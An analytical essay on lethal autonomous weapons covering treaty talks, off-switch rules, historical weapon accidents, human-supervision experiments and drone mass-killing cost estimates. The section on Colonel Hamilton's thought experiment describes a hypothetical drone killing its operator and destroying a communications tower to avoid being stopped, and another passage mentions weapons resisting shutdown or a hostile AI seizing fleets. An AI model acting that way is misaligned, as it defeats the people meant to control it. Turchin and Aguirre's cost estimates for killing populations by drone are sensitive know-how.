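Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), listed the ability to deactivate a weapon among the points that states should keep. Austria later said that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The December wording therefore shows what the negotiators were discussing, but not necessarily what they accepted. The chair told delegates the following week that the adopted report still required control and human judgment and specified measures for exercising them. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations.

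#### The vote that never came

The report then went to the CCW Review Conference, where most countries wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. At the halfway point, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favor in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish a treaty within one year. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty.

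UN talks on an autonomous weapons treaty collapsed in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, the countries settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus", by 2028, an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

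CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, all big arms producers. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the United States and Russia as reluctant and lists them among the countries that have the technology. Both governments had argued that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report from March carried by ThePrint. That argument is stronger for the treatment of civilians, whom the law already protects from deliberate attack, than for off-switches, which it covers much less.

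A binding version might have reduced the risk of extinction by accident, by making it more likely that a faulty fleet had a timer or a boundary. It would do much less against a leader who had decided to kill civilians on a vast scale, since that leader would already be breaking long-established rules of war. The proposal most relevant to slaughterbots came from the ICRC (2026), which wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. If countries obeyed such a ban, they would have no lawful reason to stockpile the drones in Turchin's scenario, and there would be fewer for a hacker or a hostile AI to seize.

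### Who should hold the switch

The rules above mostly assume that the military using a weapon also controls its off-switch. When a weapon runs on a commercial AI model, the company that supplies the model may also have some power over the weapon. This became an issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger to security.

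In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

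The government's worry resembles General Power's fear about missiles, except that it concerns a supplier rather than the Soviet Union. A second switch-holder could be valuable to everyone else if the first had ordered the attack. But a company might misuse the switch or lose control of it to a hacker, and it could not switch off a copy of its model on a drone with no communications link. Neither ruling settles whether an autonomous weapon should have a second switch-holder, though the appeals ruling suggests that a supplier who wanted to be one would have trouble selling to the Pentagon.

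### What rules cannot show

Outsiders would find it hard to check whether armies obey these rules. Amended Protocol II leaves each state to punish violations by people or on territory under its control, and otherwise relies on consultations and annual reports, with no provision for inspectors.

Drones would be even harder to inspect than mines. Inspectors could test a sample of mines and count how many destroyed themselves, but a drone's timer and boundary may be software, which the owner could change the day after an inspection. Turkey's delegate also put on record that the Geneva report should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Without access to those, outsiders would struggle to confirm that a stop function existed, and would find it even harder to detect a secret programme.

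Armed groups are also hard to control through written rules. Amended Protocol II binds every party to a civil war, including rebels, and forbids states to transfer mines to anyone except a state or a state agency. Armenia wanted the Geneva text to address the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons, but found that the revised draft covered neither. Even a strict transfer rule would not stop a group from building its own drones from commercial parts, and such a group would have little reason to add a timer.

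## What deployed weapons show

People have had to rely on accident inquiries, bomb-clearance teams and examinations of wreckage to learn how armies use these weapons in practice. The four fatal incidents below killed 15 people, nine of them because of a gun on its manual setting. This death toll is far below any definition of a global catastrophe. The incidents are useful mainly as evidence of how stop functions perform once something has gone wrong.

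### Defences with a crew beside them

Ship and base defences should be the easiest autonomous weapons to stop. The best-studied example is Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of working with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

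According to Hawley, the automatic mode's rules for firing came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is busier and objects are much easier to misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to trust it after using it against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

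Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi missiles saw what their radar display marked as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic identification query and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without alerting its crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

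The Patriot crew had followed the rules, and US Central Command also concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry put much of the blame on the rules themselves, and on software criteria broad enough to match anti-radiation missiles from around the world when only Iraq's were a concern. It also blamed training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, which might have saved it.

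As an improvised safeguard, commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

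The stop function worked until the officer unknowingly removed it. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgement hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The shootings ended when the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched nothing more in that war. As Hawley points out, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating the system manually in future.

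How bad this record looks depends on whether the mistakes are counted per engagement or per friendly flight. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, all successfully or probably so. Adding the two friendly aircraft it shot down gives 11 engagements, 18 percent of them against friends. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one flight in 20,500. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots. An autonomous weapon searching a city for a few combatants would have the same problem, probably in a worse form.

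People made the same kind of mistake without automation. The board also describes an American aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery because its crew mistook the battery for an enemy one. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F and almost hit another, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The shootdown would be a failure of automation only if the ship was firing automatically.

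### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun at an army training centre in Lohatla, South Africa, killed nine soldiers and injured 15. Early press reports made the gun sound like a robot out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried to stop it.

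The official account is quite different. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, Lekota (2007), then defence minister, told parliament that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. All were set to manual, with their barrels clamped in position. Technicians repaired a stoppage in the gun at the right-hand end. When it fired again, it swung all the way to the left and sent 15 to 20 shells down the line of guns.

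A board of inquiry found a mechanical cause, a broken connection to the gearbox that turns the gun (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police also ruled out software, according to Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*. A defence IT expert told Engelbrecht that the crew seemed not to have fitted end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning outside its permitted arc.

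Nobody had time to intervene, but accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. Lekota's written statement gives less than a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht gives two seconds for eight shells. Each barrel of this gun normally fires about nine rounds a second, so 15 to 20 shells would have taken roughly two seconds. None of these accounts explains why the gun stopped firing. It probably didn't run out of ammunition, since a full magazine held 137 rounds.

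The accident is evidence that many weapons in a fleet can share a fault without the army knowing. About a fifth of the army's guns had the same broken part, and the army found out only after nine people had died. The accident also supports using a stop function that needs neither software nor a quick reaction, because a metal end-stop would have prevented the deaths if the expert was right about the end-stops. It is no evidence about how well autonomous weapons select targets, because the gun was not selecting them.

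### Sentry guns and loitering munitions

A sentry gun is fixed in place, and its owner can cut the power or stop reloading it. It is harder to find out what sentry guns have done. There is no well-documented case of South Korea's SGR-A1 killing anyone in its autonomous mode. Israel has used sentry guns on the Gaza border, but an operator at a screen decides when to fire, so their record is evidence about remote-controlled weapons.

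Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that hunts for radars and attacks them without anyone's approval. If it finds no radar, it destroys itself at the end of its flight. The people under attack also have a kind of off-switch, because they can turn off the radar so that Harpy has no signal to follow. But that may be all the attacker wanted, because without the radar they can't see incoming aircraft.

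Harpy has been in service since the 1990s. It recognises a radio signal that civilians do not emit, and it can attack only once. The related Harop sends video to an operator, who chooses the target and can call off the dive. Azerbaijan used the Harop extensively against Armenian forces in 2020. Much less is public about Harpy's use in combat, including how often its self-destruct mechanism has worked.

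### How often self-destruct devices fail

The best field data on self-destruct devices come from the M85, an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams and is much simpler than an autonomous weapon. An artillery shell scatters 49 of them, and each should explode when it hits the ground. If the impact fuze fails, a slow-burning backup should set off the bomblet. Manufacturers and several governments said that fewer than 1 percent were left as duds, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74 percent.

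*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared how often bomblets failed in tests and in Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. In Norwegian trials that year, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed, or 1.11 percent. At the three strike sites in southern Lebanon where clearance teams could establish a failure rate, it was at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent. These rates are about ten times the trial rate, even though conditions in Lebanon were fairly good. The bomblets were quite new, the ground was mostly hard, and professional soldiers had fired them under little pressure.

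The sample is biased, because researchers heard about a site only if somebody had found duds there, but this bias cannot explain a tenfold gap. If 1 percent of bomblets failed independently, a shell carrying 49 would leave at least one dud 39 percent of the time, and the average failure rate among those shells would be only about 2.6 percent. King and colleagues also excluded shells that had failed to open properly. Including them would have raised the measured failure rate.

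The Norwegian trials barely tested the self-destruct device. The bomblets fell on hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always worked, so the device was needed in only 35 of them. It failed in nine of those, or 26 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 42 percent. The bomblets' overall failure rate was low mostly because the impact fuze worked so well. Without any self-destruct devices, it would have risen only to 1.38 percent.

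The other 95 duds had never armed, and the backup works only on an armed bomblet. In Lebanon, King and colleagues found bomblets damaged before arming, which disabled both the impact fuze and the backup. The M85's two mechanisms for exploding were therefore much less independent than they looked.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says that no newer cluster munition changes these conclusions. The organisation clears unexploded bomblets and campaigns against cluster munitions, so it is not neutral, but Norway's defence research establishment also contributed to the original study.

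The 10 percent figure doesn't apply directly to drones. Firing a bomblet from a gun spins it violently and can damage it in ways a drone would never experience. A drone with a failed self-destruct device also runs out of power eventually, whereas a dud bomblet can kill someone years later. The gap between failure rates in tests and in combat is more likely to carry over. In the earlier example of 100,000 weapons, a real failure rate of 10 percent would leave 10,000 running instead of 1,000.

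### Drones that finish an attack alone

Heavy jamming in the war between Russia and Ukraine has given both sides a reason to build drones that can work without a command link. In the common, semi-autonomous version, an operator picks a target on a video screen, and the drone locks on and flies the last stretch by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that until now machine vision had been used at scale only in this final stage. Once the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack, but the drone has only a short distance left to fly.

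Russia appears to have gone further on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where software was supposed to choose the exact target. The software had apparently been trained to recognise propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

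The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting a radio signal. The investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in drones of this type but no antennas for contact with an operator, so nobody could have called off the attack after launch. The drone that killed the civilians stopped being dangerous when it exploded, and others failed to detonate and came down largely intact.

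It is debatable whether the drone that killed the three people was an autonomous weapon. The operator chose the petrol station, but the drone selected which tank to hit without further human action, which would make it autonomous. If the tanks at one station count as a "target group" that the operator had selected, it was semi-autonomous. For larger risks, it matters more that the drone had one programmed destination and one explosive charge, and was not searching for people to attack.

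The evidence is good, but it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a stake in the story. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones with the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. The New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, told The Insider's source that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

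### How far autonomous targeting has spread

By late 2026, automatic guidance in the last part of an attack was routine in Ukraine, but automatic target selection was still experimental. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. As of August, Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests.

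The equipment is not much of an obstacle. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars and that resellers sell it in Russia, although the company does not. Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile in August. That alone does not show that the missile chooses its own targets, because the same computer can keep a missile on course by comparing the ground below with stored images. McAuliffe (2026) expects more of this in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. That forecast seems reasonable, but headlines about "fully autonomous" drones can make trials sound like mass deployment.

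Makers' claims deserve more caution, since a company selling an autonomous drone benefits from a reputation for combat use. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. Outsiders could not confirm this, a usual problem with weapons that can be switched between autonomous and operator control.

The first autonomous attack may have happened in Libya in 2020, but this is still unproven. The UN experts who reported it in 2021 described the Kargu-2 drone as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. But they also wrote that drones had "remotely engaged" the retreating soldiers, which could mean that people were in control. They did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2. Its maker has said that the drone attacks only when an operator presses the button.

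### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a drone simulation that became famous but never took place. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and lost points when a human operator refused permission to attack, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

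News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation, and some readers thought a real person had died. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". The story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run the simulation. Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible.

The thought experiment illustrates a real problem. If a designer rewards a system only for destroying targets, anything that interrupts the attack lowers its score, including being switched off. But the thought experiment only describes how such a system might behave, so it should not appear in lists of accidents.

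### Few cases and a lot of secrecy

A record of so few accidents cannot rule out rare failures. If armies had used autonomous swarms 3,000 times without losing control of one, statisticians would put the chance of losing control at no more than about one in 1,000 per use, with 95 percent confidence. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials.) This estimate assumes each use is an independent test of the same kind of swarm, so it would not cover a software fault that appeared only after an update. Nobody outside the militaries involved knows how many times they have used real swarms.

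Armies and manufacturers also publish their failures late, if at all. The US military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*), and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Israel did not release data on its M85 strikes, so researchers had to count duds on the ground. Most known cases involve friendly casualties, foreign investigators or an enemy with a reason to publicise the wreckage. A malfunction that killed a few civilians in a remote area might never become public.

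The largest gap in the evidence concerns weapons that resist being stopped. The Patriot batteries followed the Air Force's restrictions, the South African gun had a broken part, and the drones in Zaporizhzhia had no receiver to get orders. No army has publicly reported trying to switch off a capable weapon that was acting to prevent the shutdown, or trying to regain control of a large fleet from a hostile AI system. In the recorded cases, the more common problem was that the people in charge did not realise in time that they needed to stop the weapon.

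## What experiments show about human supervision

In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which targets are wrong, so they can count how many a weapon's supervisors fail to reject. Accident investigators have had only a few cases to study, and have to reconstruct what the supervisors saw and thought.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, for automation bias. Each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds a teammate then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, was well tested or still in testing, and gave right or wrong advice.

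People with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They did so an estimated 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this peak to a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a crew with a little AI training might defer to a machine more often than a crew with none.

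These rates understate how often people switched when the advice disagreed with them. Advice that is right half the time will agree with a participant's first answer in about half the rounds, and in those rounds there is no reason to switch. When the advice disagreed, people probably switched a third to a half of the time. Switching was sometimes the correct choice, since some of the advice was right.

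In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at the mistakes separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the paper estimates, using a statistical model, that the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

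Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of machines. The figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of rounds counted, it seems to include rounds in which people were already right and had nothing to change.

In the largest recent test on military personnel, participants also distrusted the AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed aversion to the AI rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same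 research. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, but this difference disappeared when they got more detail.

This is good evidence that soldiers won't approve whatever a computer suggests, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because a supervisor who distrusts all AI advice equally will reject good strikes as well as bad ones. More detail improves supervision only if it raises approval of the right strikes more than of the wrong ones. Shereshevsky also warns against relying too much on a single study.

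Other volunteers have trusted machines too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians, and they reversed their identifications when a robot adviser disagreed at random. These results may differ from the earlier ones partly because the images were ambiguous, so participants had less reason to trust what they saw.

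Press reports from Gaza that operators approved AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds also seem to conflict with the Israeli experiment. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a careful operator could have done little to reduce the overall error rate.

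### Watching several weapons at once

Supervisors of a fleet also have to divide their attention. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each participant completed one half-hour session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13. Occasionally a text message cancelled a target, and the operator had to make sure no drone attacked it.

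The drones destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Each person had roughly three chances to make this mistake in the busy sessions and two in the quiet ones, so the error rates were about one in five and one in 24. The numbers are small, but the difference was statistically significant.

Overloaded operators did better when they neglected some of their drones. One operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, took almost five minutes to notice that one drone had stopped following its plan, and missed six targets. Neglecting some drones may make sense for completing a mission, but it is a bad way to supervise weapons that can fire by themselves.

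One person can supervise more vehicles when each needs less help. In a simulation with 42 US Navy personnel, each person redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles that otherwise flew themselves. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles. The results suggested that people start to struggle once they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

One person can direct far more robots by giving orders to groups. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied a US military exercise in November 2021 with up to 139 aerial drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles. A commander in a virtual-reality headset chose tactics, such as surveying a building, and software assigned the vehicles. According to engineers.scot (2024), Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play.

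Adams and colleagues used sensors and a computer model to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Of the 12,181 estimates, 3.2 percent were above the overload threshold, or about half an hour in 17 hours. However, the exercise had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system, and their targets were printed tags and electronic beacons. The study measured whether the commanders could run a mission, which is easier than noticing that one robot among 150 is about to attack the wrong person.

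### Six checks a minute

An operator who needs 10 seconds to check an attack can check 6 a minute. If 100 reusable drones each attack once a minute, one operator would leave 94 attacks a minute unchecked. Checking all 100 would take 17 operators working without a pause, or 24 if each is busy only 70 percent of the time.

Attacks also tend to come in bursts. If ten requests arrive together, the operator will not get to the last one for 90 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, warn that such waits could cause the whole system to fail.

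Supervising a whole mission avoids this bottleneck. The operator might spend ten minutes checking a plan that confines the 100 drones to one area for 15 minutes and allows them 200 attacks in total. If the software goes wrong and nobody notices, the drones can make up to 200 bad attacks. With only the time limit, they could make 1,500. At full speed they would reach the cap in two minutes, so a supervisor who took three minutes to react would be too late to prevent any of the 200.

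The disadvantage is that the operator makes one large decision instead of many small ones. If the plan mistakes a refugee camp for a barracks, all 200 attacks may be wrong. Approving each attack would give the operator 200 chances to notice the mistake, though someone who has already accepted the plan may not check carefully.

### When the supervisor does nothing

If the supervisor is busy, asleep or cut off by jamming, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, but one that the supervisor can only veto goes ahead. Patriot worked the second way in automatic mode.

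The choice of default matters a lot when there are more attacks than anyone can check. In an hour, the 100 drones would propose 6,000 attacks. Suppose 1 percent are wrong, and the supervisor checks 360 at random and approves one in ten of the wrong attacks checked. If the drones continue by default, about 57 of the 60 wrong attacks go ahead each hour. If they stop by default, about one wrong attack goes ahead every three hours.

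Most of that improvement comes from slowing the fleet by 94 percent. An army that bought the drones for their speed would be tempted to change the default, or to make each check much shorter than 10 seconds.

Experiments have not settled whether people make better decisions about each attack when a weapon needs their approval to fire or when it fires unless they veto it. In three versions of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the drones fired only when told to. In the fourth, they fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the attack, which was possible for up to 30 seconds beforehand. People with the veto and people with the most basic manual display both destroyed more wrong targets than people using the other two versions. With only three people per version, the differences in wrong targets were not statistically significant.

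In the busy sessions, operators scored worst overall with the version that came closest to having them approve a computer's suggestions. It highlighted future bottlenecks and recommended rescheduling attacks, and operators made extra work for themselves by requesting too many delays. In an earlier study by other researchers, people who approved a computer's proposals did best, but a follow-up found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell still doubted that a veto was enough for releasing weapons, because people with a veto seemed content to let the computer fire without checking it closely.

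### Human judgement is fallible too

A supervisor can make things worse by overruling a machine that was right. In Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Many of them would have done better to follow a well-tested algorithm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

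This is a good argument for using machines to help identify targets, but a weaker one for removing the supervisor. When a weapon stops by default, a wrong attack happens only if both the software and the supervisor make a mistake. Even a mediocre supervisor will therefore prevent some wrong attacks, as long as the supervisor and the software don't tend to make the same mistakes. But the supervisor will also block some correct attacks, which could get people killed if the weapon is defending a ship.

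### Volunteers and crews

Volunteers in a laboratory have less at stake than crews under fire. The West Point cadets, for example, completed a survey for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course grade. Fear and exhaustion might make real crews defer more to a machine, or ignore it, as the Vincennes crew did.

Low stakes can also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies showing the bias had used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks. When experts did tasks like those in their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

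A bigger problem is that these experiments don't test how well people catch rare errors. The aircraft teammate contradicted participants in about every other round, which would keep most people alert. A real weapon might be right thousands of times before it makes a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Making a weapon more accurate could therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

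The aircraft experiments also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. That failure is more relevant to a person on the loop, who may see nothing unusual until the attack is over. According to War on the Rocks, software may also narrow a commander's options before the commander sees them. The commander then could not overrule the software's advice in favour of an option it had left out.

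### What a supervisor can prevent

Supervision works best against a single mistaken attack, when the supervisor has time to check the target and can see it without relying on the software. Kahn and colleagues left the harder aircraft-identification rounds out of their analysis of mistakes because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice they were given. A supervisor who sees only the software's label for a target cannot verify it either.

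A mass malfunction may affect the supervisor's display as well as the weapons. If the approval system still works, a fleet that stops by default can attack only as fast as people approve attacks. If the supervisor can only veto attacks, most of the protection comes from limits set before launch, because the veto may come too late.

None of these experiments tested whether supervisors would refuse a deliberate order to kill civilians. According to a reader's summary posted on Schneier on Security, participants in *Black Box Warfare* who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, which gives some reason to doubt that supervisors would refuse. Soldiers do sometimes refuse such orders, and the more soldiers an attack needs, the more chances there are for a refusal to hinder it. For the 100 drones to attack at full speed, at least 17 people would have to keep approving the killings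 if each attack required approval, but only one if a single operator could approve the whole mission.

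## How many weapons it would take to kill everyone

A single-use drone kills about one person, so killing all 8.2 billion people alive would take billions of drones even if none failed. Turchin and Aguirre have both estimated the cost of mass killing by drone, and their figures are low enough to take seriously. But we can't reliably estimate the cost of finding and killing the last people on a remote island from the cost of killing someone in a crowded city.

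### One drone per person

In 2018, Turchin started with a deliberately oversimplified model that left out defences and motives. It assumed 10 billion people, somewhat more than the real population, and one drone per person. Small drones with cameras then sold for $30, so the fleet would cost $300 billion, not counting delivery. Turchin thought that was too much even for a superpower. He assumed a government would pay at most $100 billion, roughly the price of the largest American submarine programmes, which allows $10 per drone.

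Turchin expected prices to fall because manufacturers learn to produce things more cheaply as they make more of them. A cost calculator gave a sevenfold drop in unit cost for a thousandfold rise in output, or about 18 percent for each doubling. A drone with a bulk price of just under $10 would then cost about $1.30, and $100 billion would buy more than 75 billion of them.

Turchin assumed too much growth in drone production. He used a forecast that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021, with sales doubling every two years. Maas and colleagues put 2020 sales at about five million and cite a projection of 9.6 million for 2030. Hobbyists are therefore not going to push the price down to a dollar, and a government that wanted dollar drones would have to create the demand itself. The $30 drone was also a toy that had no weapon and couldn't pick out a person. The small computers that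 Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each, many times Turchin's price for the whole weapon.

In Turchin's estimate, military defences add only about a billion drones to the 10 billion. Killing someone on a warship, in a bunker or at a defended base might take hundreds of drones, but only a few million people are in such places. Turchin counts everyone else as undefended because he thinks people could not live in their basements for more than a few days.

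Turchin then turned the common objections into conditions that would all have to hold before drones became a global risk:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly on a larger carrier.
- They can get through defences and outnumber the people they are attacking.
- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after small drones get AI as good as a self-driving car's.
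- An arms race, a world war or widespread state collapse leads governments to build huge fleets, and then an order, a cyberattack or a mistaken command turns the fleets on civilians.

Turchin's estimate that the chance of extinction is about 1 percent is not based on a calculation, and is best read as meaning unlikely but not negligible. Five conditions that each had a 40 percent chance of holding would give the same number if they were independent, since 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. These conditions are not independent, because a world war, for example, would increase production and lower prices. The fourth condition also looks less likely than it did in 2018, because AI has advanced so quickly.

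### Four hundred dollars a death

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre estimates the cost of a smaller attack. Aguirre assumes that a mass-produced drone costs $100 and that half of all drones fail, so each death costs $200. Doubling that to cover delivery gives $400 per death, or $40 million to kill 100,000 people. The drones might all fit in one 40-foot shipping container.

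Aguirre's calculation stops at 100,000 deaths. At the same rate, killing 8.2 billion people would take 16.4 billion drones in 82,000 containers and cost about $3.3 trillion. That is around 3 percent of the world's annual output, using Aguirre's rough figure for that output. The great powers together could afford it, and a few of the largest container ships could carry the drones. So if the average cost per death were really $400, expense would do little to prevent an attack on this scale.

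But the $400 price applies to a dense city, where drones from a single container can reach many people. In a thinly populated region, a container might have only a few hundred people within range, and most of its drones would go to waste.

Maas and colleagues object that governments already have cheaper ways to kill on this scale. They cite an estimate of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb and $42 million for a bomber that carries 20 of them. Including its share of the bomber, each bomb costs $7 million. Aguirre cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. If each bomb killed that many, the cost would be about $35 per death, less than a tenth of the cost per death with drones.

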